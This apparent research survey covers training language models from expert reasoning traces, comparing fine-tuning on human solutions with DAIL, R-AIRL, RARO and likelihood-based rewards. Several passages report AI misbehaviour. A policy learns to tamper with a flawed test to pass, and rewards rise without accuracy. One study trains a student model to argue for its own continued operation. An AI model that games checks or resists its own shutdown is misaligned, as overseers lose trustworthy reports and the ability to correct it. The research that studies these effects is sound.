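But the missing steps came from the middle of the trace, where long model-written traces tend to contain repeated checks and abandoned attempts that a student can do without. When Hwang and colleagues instead kept a random selection of steps, leaving gaps throughout, the average fell to 70.9%, and a smaller student, Qwen3-8B, fell from 63.9% to 58.2%. Experts also skip steps throughout a solution, so random deletion is probably the closer comparison.

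Skipped steps can't be the whole problem. The NVIDIA volunteers wrote at great length, yet training on their traces produced almost no improvement. Chandra and colleagues also had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions, with instructions not to add detail, and training on the paraphrases worked better than training on the originals.

Another explanation is that polished solutions contain no search, whereas reasoning models' traces include failed attempts and backtracking. The second NVIDIA version was meant to fix this but scored no better than the first. Du and colleagues also had a chat model add self-checks and failed attempts to its own solutions, again with no benefit. When they deleted the ten most common phrases like "but wait" from the QwQ traces, the score fell only from 19.3% to 18.7%.

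The vocabulary of search doesn't seem to matter, but real search might. When the team chose longer QwQ traces for the same problems, the majority score rose from 27.0% at around 2,000 tokens to 37.1% at around 8,000, perhaps because longer traces contain more trying and checking. The volunteers' dead ends were different because people who already had the solution added them afterwards. A recording of someone thinking aloud while stuck would be a fairer test of human search, but these experiments didn't include one.

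The lack of search in human-written reasoning also can't explain the *Shape of Thought* results. Smaller models learned more from Gemma-2-27B-IT than from people, even though it is an ordinary chat model that usually writes short, direct solutions.

### Text unlike the model's own

The explanation that fits the most experiments is that human writing is out-of-distribution for the student model, meaning unlike anything it would write itself. Supervised fine-tuning penalises the model for assigning low probability to any token in the expert's solution, and many of those tokens are improbable for reasons unrelated to mathematics, such as notation, phrasing or how much goes into one step. Much of the training therefore changes how the model writes, which can make its reasoning worse if it already reasoned well in its own way.

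Chandra and colleagues measured the mismatch by the loss at the start of training. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH, it was 0.86 per token on human traces and 0.57 on right-answer traces from Gemma-2-27B-IT. Paraphrasing the human solutions, which was meant to narrow this gap, raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. For Gemma-2-9B, the paraphrased solutions were the best training text, ahead of Gemma-2-27B-IT's own right-answer traces.

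De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the effect of authorship more cleanly in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained a student model, Qwen3.5-4B, to show concern for animal welfare, and separately to argue for its own continued operation. For each lesson, either GPT-4.1 or the student rewrote the same set of responses to produce the training text. Students trained on their own rewrites kept more of their accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, than those trained on GPT-4.1's. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered the score, while rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, did about as little harm as the student's own. The damage seems to depend on how much the text differs from the student's own writing, not on how capable its writer is.

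Models also have trouble learning to reason from text unlike their own when another model wrote it. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that models learned markedly better from their own traces than from those of DeepSeek-R1, although R1 was the stronger reasoner. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) reports that traces from a poorly matched teacher made a 12.7-billion-parameter model worse at coding. The mismatch is more extreme when the teacher is a human expert.

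Familiar text is easier to learn from, but its content also matters, and the usual measures of distance predict usefulness poorly. The paraphrases that helped so much lowered the perplexity of the human solutions only from 4.00 to 3.87. The traces full of false lemmas made the student worse, even though their starting loss of 0.59 was almost the same as that of the correct ones. *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (2026) found that choosing the traces with the lowest perplexity was a bad strategy for training Qwen2.5-1.5B to judge whether one event caused another. Longer traces with fuller explanations worked better.

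### Expanding the expert's solution

Mendes and colleagues designed their method, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), around this problem. Before training, a copy of the student reads the expert's solution and works through the problem again in its own manner, as described earlier. Suppose the problem is to find the positive integer $n$ for which $n^2+20$ is a perfect square. An expert might write:

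> Let $n^2+20=m^2$. Then $(m-n)(m+n)=20$, and by parity $n=4$.

"By parity" is enough for a reader who has seen the trick before. An expanded version would spell it out:

> Call the square $m^2$, so $m^2-n^2=20$, which factors as $(m-n)(m+n)=20$. The two factors differ by $2n$, an even number, so they are both odd or both even. Two odd numbers can't multiply to 20, so both are even. The pairs are 1 × 20, 2 × 10 and 4 × 5, and only 2 × 10 fits. So $m-n=2$ and $m+n=10$, which gives $m=6$ and $n=4$. This is correct, since $16+20=36$.

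For the competition problems in the study, expansion made the solutions about four times as long on average.

Expansion can also go wrong. A model that has already seen the answer might write "20 is 2 × 10, so $n=4$" without explaining why the other pairs fail. This is the rationalization shortcut described in the previous section, and DAIL has two defences against such problems.

The first method applies to models that already write long chains of thought. When such a model can see the solution, it tends to mention it in its reasoning, even when instructed not to, and to correct itself less often. Mendes and colleagues therefore generate the trace with two copies of the model. The student sees only the problem and proposes each token. The teacher, a frozen copy that also sees the expert's solution, accepts the token if it assigns it a probability of at least 0.8 and otherwise replaces it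 with one of its own. The resulting trace, which they call a mixed policy rollout, stays close to the student's unaided reasoning but follows the expert's approach. Full traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so the researchers stopped each one after 256, which means the student practises only the opening of each solution.

The second defence is in the loss. It uses another frozen copy of the model, the negative reference, which sees the final answer, if there is one, and a bare list of intermediate results without the reasoning between them. For the example above, the list might be 20, 2, 10 and 6. A model with only this information is inclined to jump from one number to the next. DAIL trains the student to match the teacher while moving away from the negative reference:

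$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,r)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_\theta\,\|\,M_{\mathrm{T}}\big)-\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_\theta\,\|\,M_{\mathrm{NR}}\big)\Big)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the expanded trace for problem $x$, and $M_\theta$, $M_{\mathrm{T}}$ and $M_{\mathrm{NR}}$ are the next-token probabilities of the student, the teacher and the negative reference at position $t$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same measure of distance that RLHF uses in its penalty. The researchers set $\gamma$, the weight on the negative reference, to 0.1.

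Suppose the next part of a trace could be either an explanation of why 4 × 5 fails or just the answer. The teacher gives the explanation a probability of 0.8, and the negative reference gives it 0.3. Without the second term, the loss is lowest when the student also gives it 0.8. The second term moves that minimum to about 0.84. This shift is small at any one token, and it disappears wherever the two frozen copies agree, as they do on most ordinary wording.

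### What DAIL achieved in mathematics

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed all 32 attempts at each of the 417 competition problems. Mendes and colleagues trained the model on the expanded solutions. They compared the result with the untrained model and with one trained on the same problems by GRPO, using a reward for correct answers. Pass@128 is the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is correct.

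| Test | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | DAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (60 problems) | pass@1 | 9.8% | 9.0% | 8.8% |
| | pass@128 | 51.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| BeyondAIME (100 problems) | pass@1 | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| | pass@128 | 41.0% | 40.0% | 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (400 problems) | pass@1 | 6.8% | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| | pass@128 | 33.5% | 32.8% | 37.8% |

DAIL improved only pass@128, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 128 attempts. On a single attempt, the trained model did no better than before, and on two of the tests it did slightly worse. Training let the model find solutions it couldn't find earlier but didn't make it more reliable. That is useful if something can pick out the correct attempt, or as preparation for reinforcement learning, which needs occasional successes to learn from.

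Training the model to imitate the original human solutions directly did worse than no training at all. The model got some of the best scores on the 417 training problems but did poorly on new ones, so it had learned the solutions without learning how to find them. Giving the model only the final answer and letting it construct its own justification also failed, so both the expert's steps and the rewriting were needed.

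The contrastive term added little on BeyondAIME. Training the student to match the teacher, with no negative reference, gave a pass@128 of 44%, and the full loss gave 46%, a difference of two problems out of 100. The term made more of a difference when the alternative was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the expanded traces.

The 669 olympiad proofs are closer to the case where expert traces are attractive, since a proof has no final answer for a program to check. Mendes and colleagues trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, which already write long chains of thought, and tested them on problems that do have checkable answers. They capped the reasoning at between 512 and 4,096 tokens. The trained models solved more problems within 128 attempts and roughly matched the original models with half as many tokens. Their performance on science questions mostly held steady. These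 caps are tight for models that can reason for tens of thousands of tokens, so some of the gain may come from reaching an answer sooner.

How well the method works depends on the student model. A Llama model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 went from 45% to 57% on BeyondAIME at the largest cap. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics, stayed at 24% when allowed 128 attempts and did slightly worse when allowed only one. Presumably, the weaker model couldn't expand the expert solutions because it couldn't follow them.

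Ordinary distillation remains competitive when a stronger model is available. At 4,096 tokens, the student reached 55% with traces from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 49% with DAIL, although DAIL was ahead at 512 tokens. DAIL has the advantage of not needing a stronger model.

### Other ways to use a human solution

Two other groups, working with newer student models, also got more out of human solutions by changing how the model used them. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 4,428 olympiad-level problems. They showed the model part of a human solution as a hint, then had it solve the problem from the beginning in its own words. They fine-tuned it on the successful attempts, mixed with correct solutions it had found without hints. This worked much better than fine-tuning on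 the raw human solutions, and the gap remained after reinforcement learning.

In their comparison, a model trained only on its own unaided successes learned faster at first during reinforcement learning, but ended up scoring lower on all three test sets than the model that had hints. The unaided model could only practise what it could already do. Wu and colleagues conclude that the human solutions introduced reasoning that the model couldn't reliably discover by exploring.

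Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, used even less of the expert's text. Their model, also a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, compares its own failed attempt with a human solution, finds the first wrong step, and writes a single replacement step. On 334 problems the model had failed in all 128 attempts, continuing from the mistake gave a correct answer 0.07% of the time, compared with 1.56% when continuing from the replacement step. When the model had to find and correct the mistake without the human solution, the success rate was only 0.17%, so most of the benefit came from the human solution.

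Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on its own reasoning up to the mistake, followed by the correction. After further reinforcement learning, its accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench was nearly 14 percentage points higher than the original model's. They found that this made better use of the human solutions than fine-tuning on those solutions directly.

All the student models in these experiments were open-weight, and most were small, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. An expert's prose might be closer to what a larger model already writes, or imitating it might cause a larger model to lose more of its existing ability.

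Having the student rewrite the training text in its own words can weaken what it learns. In the experiments on animal welfare and self-preservation, the student's own rewrites protected its science scores, but GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the intended behaviour more strongly. This may not matter for a mathematical proof, because its content survives a change of wording. The doctor's note about the warfarin patient is a harder case, because part of its value lies in what the doctor thinks of first and how much weight each risk gets. A model that retells the note in its own words may return to its own priorities.

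de la Fuente and Conmy found a way to keep the foreign text and avoid most of the damage. They trained Qwen3-32B on reasoning that Claude had written, and mixed in the student's own answers to unrelated, ordinary requests. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on GPQA and kept the behaviour they were teaching. It didn't work when Claude wrote the ordinary answers as well, and when the student's answers came only after the main training, the new behaviour faded. They tried this with a model's traces, not a human expert's.

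## Can a reward be learned from expert examples?

A model that only imitates an expert gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. A reward can score any text, so the model could attempt problems itself and learn from the scores. If it called warfarin a painkiller halfway through an attempt, a good reward would score a continuation that corrects the mistake above one that builds on it.

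Learning a reward from expert traces is hard because the traces show good reasoning without showing what makes it good, and they include no bad reasoning for comparison.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000, infers a reward that the expert's behaviour comes close to maximising. Many rewards fit, even if we assume the expert is nearly optimal. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, including the expert's. To choose among these rewards, we need something to compare the expert with, and the obvious candidate is the model in training.

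Fanconi and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\phi}\,\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y^E\sim p_E}\big[R_\phi(y^E)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R_\phi(y)\big]$$

Here $y^E$ is an expert trace, $y$ is a trace from the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $R_\phi$ is the reward. Training adjusts the reward's parameters $\phi$ to widen the gap between the average scores of expert and policy traces. It adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to close the gap by raising the policy's average score, since the policy can't affect the expert's. If expert traces average 2 and policy traces average −1, the gap is 3. Once the policy's average has risen to 1.5, the gap is only 0.5, and the reward must be adjusted to score some other difference between the traces. Ideally this continues until no reward can separate them.

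In 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon used a classifier to make learning a reward from expert examples practical for simulated control tasks. The classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner trains to have its behaviour classified as the expert's. Papers on language models call the classifier a discriminator, a judge or a critic.

### How R-AIRL turns traces into a reward

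Fanconi and colleagues propose Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL). Its critic is the same kind of language model as the policy, but with the next-token prediction layer replaced by one that outputs a single number for each token.

Suppose the warfarin case is an exam question with several painkillers to choose from, and the expert's trace ends in paracetamol. The policy generates eight traces. Any that also end in paracetamol join the expert's trace in a positive set, and the rest go into a negative set. The negative set also includes corrupted copies of the expert's trace, which keep its style but contain mistakes. For the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, a program creates these copies by flipping the signs of operations, changing numbers slightly, or swapping the final answer with an earlier figure. For the multiple-choice datasets, MedReason and MMLU-Pro, ChatGPT-5.2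 creates them by writing a plausible argument for each wrong option.

The critic then learns to give a probability $D$ near 1 to tokens from the positive set and near 0 to tokens from the negative set. In the sparse version it scores only the last token, after reading the whole trace. In the interval version it scores every fifteenth token, and in the dense version every token. The method converts each probability into a reward:

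$$r=\log D-\log(1-D)$$

A probability of one half gives a reward of zero. Suppose the sparse critic scores four attempts at the same question. The last column shows the weight GRPO gives each one.

| Attempt | Critic's probability | Reward | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | +1.48 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.41 | +0.08 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −1.39 | −1.32 |

The update makes the first attempt much more likely and the last much less likely. The third becomes slightly less likely because its reward was below the group average. In the dense version, the method averages the rewards over the whole trace before the update and gives every token the same weight, so even a dense reward doesn't identify which step was at fault.

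The critic first trains alone for 250 steps, then gets three updates for every policy update so that its scores keep up with the policy's changing output. It also keeps training on traces from the 50 most recent batches, which stops it from forgetting the policy's earlier mistakes.

### What R-AIRL achieved

Fanconi and colleagues compared R-AIRL with supervised fine-tuning on the same traces and, separately, with a verifiable reward for correct answers. The scores below are for the sparse version.

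| Test | Student | Imitation | R-AIRL, sparse | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
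| | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

R-AIRL beat imitation in seven of the nine settings, but only the gains on GSM8K are clearly larger than the margins of error, which are about two points either way. GSM8K is the only one of the three datasets with traces written by people. Imitating those traces may have held the students back, as with the human solutions in the previous section, but the comparison doesn't include the untrained models, so we can't tell how much of the gap this explains. On the much harder AIME competition problems, Qwen3-4B scored between 2% and 5% with either method.

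More detailed rewards made training less stable. Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.4% on GSM8K with the dense reward, compared with 85.8% with the sparse one. Fanconi and colleagues attribute such failures to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which add up to a noisy reward. In some runs the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy didn't. But Qwen3-4B reached 89.6% with the dense reward, almost the same as with the sparse one.

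R-AIRL infers its reward from expert traces, but it relies heavily on comparing final answers. In the two multiple-choice datasets, every positive trace ends in the expert's answer and every negative one ends in a different answer, so a critic could separate them perfectly from the answers alone. In a separate test on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B scored 56% when the labels took the answer into account, but only 31% when all expert traces were labelled good and all the policy's traces bad. Anyone who can compare answers automatically could also use that comparison as a verifiable reward, which did better than R-AIRL in all nine settings.

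The learned reward can also be used after training to choose among a model's answers. The researchers had each trained model answer every question 16 times and kept the answer with the highest reward. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 percentage points. The largest gain was for the Qwen2.5-7B model that had collapsed under the dense reward, but it still reached only 55.7%. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, is more competitive when there are many samples. For a Qwen2.5-7B trained by imitation, choosing by reward added 11.3 points on GSM8K with 16 samples, compared with 15.6 for majority voting. With only two samples, choosing by reward added 6.0 points and majority voting added almost nothing.

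A dense reward can also help locate errors in reasoning. The researchers changed one operator or number in a correct GSM8K solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the drop came within one token of the change 65.8% of the time, against about 12% by chance. With the interval version, it came within seven tokens 86.1% of the time, against about 56% by chance. These are good results for a critic trained without step-by-step labels. However, the critic had trained on the same kinds of corruption, so finding a natural mistake in a doctor's reasoning could be much harder.

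### Rewarding similarity to the expert's next step

R-AIRL requires two models to train against each other, which takes more computing power and can go wrong. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by comparing the model's text directly with the expert's, one step at a time. They cut each expert solution into steps. For each step, the model sees the problem and the expert's earlier steps, writes some reasoning of its own, and then writes the next step. The reward applies only to the step:

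$$R=\frac{2M}{T}$$

$T$ is the combined length of the model's step and the expert's, and $M$ is the total length of the stretches that match. If the expert's step is 60 characters long, the model's is 40, and 35 characters match, the reward is 2 × 35/100, or 0.7. The model's reasoning isn't scored, so it can take whatever form helps the model get the step right.

Character-by-character similarity to an expert's step is a crude measure of quality. If the expert wrote "so n=4", the wrong step "so n=5" scores 0.83, while a correct step in different words could score much less. But the measure gives partial credit. Even when every attempt at a hard problem ends in a wrong answer, some attempts will have steps closer to the expert's than others, so GRPO still has a training signal.

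Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 hard, mostly mathematical questions with solutions by DeepSeek R1. The table shows the average score across four mathematics tests.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Imitation of R1's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Verifiable reward | 24.5 |
| Similarity to the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity at each step | 27.6 |
| Similarity at each step, then verifiable reward | 28.3 |

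The individual scores listed for the step-by-step method average 26.9, not 27.6. Some of the tests have only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 points, and the differences between the reward methods could be partly luck. The harm from imitation is much larger than those differences. Training the model to copy the solutions lowered its score, but using the same solutions as a standard for comparison seems to have helped it a little.

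The method also worked for repairing software, where the expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet and each step was a command. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test built from real software problems, the training raised the share of problems fixed by a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 5.8% to 14.8% when the model was told which files to edit. An earlier model trained by imitation from the same starting point fixed 8.4%, though it used a different set of examples.

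Each attempt begins from the expert's earlier steps, so the model isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. The method also needs traces that divide cleanly into steps. Deng and colleagues expect it to work less well for tasks that depend on holistic intuition. These probably include many of the editorial and clinical judgements for which expert traces are attractive.

### Rewards from the likelihood of an expert's answer

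Expert answers are much easier to find than expert traces. Several methods use only the answer, and reward the model for reasoning that makes it more likely. The model reads a question $x$ and writes a chain of thought $z$. Instead of letting it continue, the method calculates the probability it would give to the expert's answer $a^\star$:

$$R=\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)$$

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses the model's probability of writing the reference answer after its reasoning as the reward. For a short answer, this equals the average reward a checker would give. If the model has a 30% chance of writing "42" after its reasoning, a checker that accepts only "42" would reward it three times in ten.

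The probability of a long answer is too small to use as a reward. Suppose the doctor's reply to the patient is 200 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.5. The whole reply then has a probability of about $6\times10^{-61}$. Better reasoning that raises each token's probability to 0.6 lifts this only to about $4\times10^{-45}$, which is still practically zero. The logarithm of the probability does register the improvement, rising from −139 to −102. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) bases its reward on this logarithm and treats the chain of thought as a hidden variable that should make the known answer more likely. Wang and colleagues used much the same measure to search for plans behind finished stories, but in the 2025 paper the policy itself learns to write the reasoning.

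Two other methods avoid the problem of length. *RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the individual tokens instead of multiplying them. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) has the model write its own answer, then measures how likely the model would be to produce the expert's answer after its own, so an answer that agrees with the expert's in substance can earn partial credit.

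*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared most of these rewards on two models with 3 billion parameters. On short mathematical answers, these rewards all worked about as well as an ordinary verifiable reward from a checker. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 21% to 57% with the logarithm and to 56% with the verifiable reward.

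When the expert answers were long proofs, using their plain probability as the reward taught the model nothing. Using the logarithm made the proofs easier to predict, but no more than supervised fine-tuning did, and the reasoning almost disappeared. Qwen's chain of thought shrank from about 226 tokens to five, including the formatting. The untrained models already predicted the expert's answer better after a shorter chain of thought, so training may have rewarded brevity at first. When the researchers forced the model to keep reasoning, its results got worse. They note that *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* did overtake supervised fine-tuning on long answers, with about ten times as much training.

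### RARO: learning from answers with a critic

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) also trains a model from expert answers alone, but uses a critic to score the model's answers. In its method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), a single Qwen2.5 model serves as both policy and critic. The policy receives a question and writes its reasoning and an answer. The critic receives the question and two unlabelled answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, without the reasoning behind either. It reasons about the answers, then either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie.

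In the mathematical tasks, the policy gets a reward of 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie, and 0 if the critic identifies the expert's answer. The critic gets 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie, and 0 for a mistake. A critic that can't tell the answers apart would average 0.5 by guessing, so it does better by declaring a tie. Without the tie option, the rewards for a policy as good as the expert would be random.

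The game has a justification in terms of likelihood. For a model that reasons before it answers, the probability of an expert answer is a sum over every chain of thought that could lead to it, which is far too many to calculate. Cai and colleagues show that the reward can be trained to raise this probability indirectly. If the policy is always the best one for the current reward $r_\phi$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model, the likelihood $\mathcal{L}$ of the expert answers changes with the reward's parameters as

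$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert answers}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy answers}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]\Big)$$

Raising the reward of expert answers and lowering that of the policy's answers therefore makes the expert answers more likely. In practice, the policy is never fully optimal, and the version that compares pairs of answers and allows ties departs from the derivation, so this argument motivates RARO but doesn't guarantee the result.

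The researchers tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24, and the expert examples came from GPT-5. DeepMath is a large collection of math problems with known answers. For the third task, the expert examples were about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website. For each poem, GPT-5 wrote a request that the poem might have answered. GPT-5 also judged the model's poems against the originals for 256 requests. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and the share of the model's poems that beat the originals for the third.

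| Training | Countdown (1.5B model) | DeepMath (7B) | Poetry (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Imitation of expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| DPO, preferring the expert's answer to the model's | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Likelihood of the expert's answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Verifiable reward | 57.7% | 66.2% | not possible |

RARO did better than every other method that didn't use a checker. The likelihood reward was the next best on DeepMath, where answers are short, but it did little for poetry, as the results on long answers suggested. The poetry result is the most interesting because no program can check a poem, but Cai and colleagues relied entirely on GPT-5 to judge the poems and didn't ask human readers.

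RARO's policy learned to search for solutions without any example of a search. On a Countdown problem that required making 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6, the trained model tried 19 combinations, noting whether each was too high or too low, before it found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). By contrast, adding phrases such as "but wait" to traces for imitation had not improved the NVIDIA team's model. The RARO model's accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens for reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096.

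For the warfarin patient, RARO would use the doctor's reply and ignore the notes. DeepMath includes reasoning traces, but Cai and colleagues discarded them. Their results are evidence that experts' answers can make a good criterion, but leave open whether experts' reasoning would have helped further. If a model can work out for itself how to reach an expert's answer, paying the expert to explain it may be unnecessary.

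The critic is again useful after training. Using it to choose among 16 attempts in a knockout tournament raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath to 68.4%. But training took longer than with a checker, because each step took 15% to 32% more time and RARO needed more steps while the critic first learned its task.

### When the critic learns style

A critic is scored on how well it separates expert text from model text, and the easiest differences to find are often superficial. If the doctor writes short, plain replies and the model often uses bullet points, the critic can score well by checking for bullet points. The model can then raise its reward by dropping them, without learning any medicine.

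*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening with 22,000 human-written bug fixes for short Python programs. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with only a critic's score as the reward, it learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but it didn't fix any more bugs. Small edits are visible in every example, whereas the critic can judge correctness only by working out what the program does. In story writing, too, training with only a critic kept the model's stories similar to human ones, but their quality was lower than with a reward based on quality.

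R-AIRL's unusual labels address this. The policy's successful traces are labeled positive and corrupted expert traces negative, so both sets contain both styles and style no longer reveals the label. In the GSM8K test with Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation between a trace's reward and its correctness was 0.18 when the labels depended only on who wrote the trace, 0.47 when they took the answer's correctness into account, and 0.54 when corrupted traces were also added. The full version also cut the reward's correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11. But this method requires answers that a program can compare, so it wouldn't work for the doctor's reply.

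Damani and colleagues instead use the critic only to score style and leave correctness to a checker. They multiply the critic's probability by a verifiable reward, so a fix that fails its tests gets zero however human it looks, and one that passes gets the critic's probability as its reward. R-AIRL's logarithmic reward would give a working fix with a probability of 0.2 a reward of −1.39, which is worse than a broken fix would get. The combined reward raised the share of bugs fixed from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. A verifiable reward alone also improved accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs even though its prompt told it not to.

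A critic can also catch cheating that a checker misses. In one of their experiments, the model solved number puzzles in code and could pass by tampering with the test. Training on the flawed test alone taught it to cheat. Adding the critic raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% and nearly stopped the cheating, because solutions that tampered with the test didn't look like the expert examples.

Damani and colleagues also limit the critic's input. In the bug-fixing task they leave out the model's reasoning, and for stories they provide only a compressed description of each one. This keeps the critic from relying on word choice or length, but someone has to decide in advance which features matter. When experts can't put their expertise into words, that decision may be as hard as writing a reward by hand.

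Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, argue that the policy may learn superficial features only at first. Once it has copied the expert's length and formatting, those features no longer help the critic, which has to find deeper differences. How far this goes should depend on the critic's ability and on how long the two train together. To test this, they trained Qwen3 models with a separate critic that sees only the final answer, and used the critic's probability as the only reward. On four-digit multiplication, this matched training with a checker. On a code version of the number puzzles, the policy learned more with larger critics. With a 32-billion-parameter critic, it surpassed the checker-trained models after 4,000 steps, though it trained for longer than they did.

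These tasks are a favourable test because their rigid answer formats leave little room for style. They still show that a critic can learn something close to correctness from examples alone, which the critic in the bug-fixing experiment didn't manage. Cai and colleagues found another sign that the critic's ability matters. When their critic had to give its verdict without reasoning first, it declared a tie every time, and the policy stopped learning.

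Even a capable critic can forget what it has learned. Cai and colleagues saw their policy cycle through a set of tricks, returning to old ones after the critic had forgotten them, so they drew half of the critic's training examples from the policy's past answers. Without those past answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. Even with them, rewards in the poetry task kept fluctuating. A critic can also become so good that every attempt scores near zero, so Bou and colleagues skip most of its updates when its accuracy gets too high.

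In their most realistic test, Bou and colleagues trained a model to write the abstract of a grant proposal from its title, using proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Scientists found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than those of leading commercial models. However, an abstract can seem real and still describe an experiment that wouldn't work, and neither the critic's reward nor this test would necessarily detect the problem.

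## Can about a hundred expert traces teach a model creative judgement?

Fiction has no correct answers to check against, and a critic that compares a story with published ones may reward little more than resemblance. In *Creative Quality Alignment* (May 2026), Zou and Xu try to teach a model literary judgement more directly by fine-tuning it on about 100 traces of an expert discussing narrative fiction. They then test whether the model has become better at telling a good story choice from a bad one.

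Zou and Xu conclude that the training improved the model's literary judgement without changing its factual judgement. The evidence for this is weak, and one of their own measurements counts against it.

### A formula for literary quality

The experiment relies on a definition of quality from a companion paper. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, propose that good writing is surprising to someone who doesn't know the context and close to inevitable for someone who does. They express this as mutual information, a quantity from information theory:

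$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

$X$ is a choice the writer makes, such as a plot turn or a line of dialogue, and $Y$ is everything that constrains it. The entropy $H(X)$ measures how uncertain the choice is before anyone knows the constraints, and $H(X\mid Y)$ measures how uncertain it is once they are known. If a scene could go in eight equally likely directions, the entropy is 3 bits. If the constraints leave two of them, still equally likely, 1 bit remains and the mutual information is 2 bits.

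The main example comes from the film *L.A. Confidential*. A detective called Ed insults a film star in a bar because he mistakes her for a prostitute who has had surgery to look like the star. By then the audience knows about a prostitution ring that specialises in lookalikes, and knows that Ed has no interest in Hollywood. His partner recognises the star but says nothing because he enjoys drama. The mistake is surprising, but it follows from all of this.

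We can score a single choice by comparing its probability with and without the context. Each halving of the probability adds one bit of surprise. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Choice | Without context | With context | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed insults the film star | 1 in 1,000 (10 bits) | 1 in 4 (2 bits) | 8 bits |
| A detective solves the case | 1 in 2 (1 bit) | nearly certain (0 bits) | 1 bit |
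| Two characters exchange random words | 1 in 1,000 (10 bits) | 1 in 1,000 (10 bits) | 0 bits |

The random words show why Zou and Xu don't simply equate quality with surprise. Nonsense is very surprising, but it stays surprising no matter how much of the story you have read.

In *Creative Quality Alignment*, $Y$ combines three constraints: what the author intends, what the audience can reasonably expect, and how people and events behave in reality. For instance, an expert judging a scene about a survivor of domestic abuse might ask whether the scene serves the story, whether readers are ready for what it reveals, and whether a survivor would act that way in public. Zou and Xu say that the public training datasets they examined mostly cover the author's craft and contain little about the other two.

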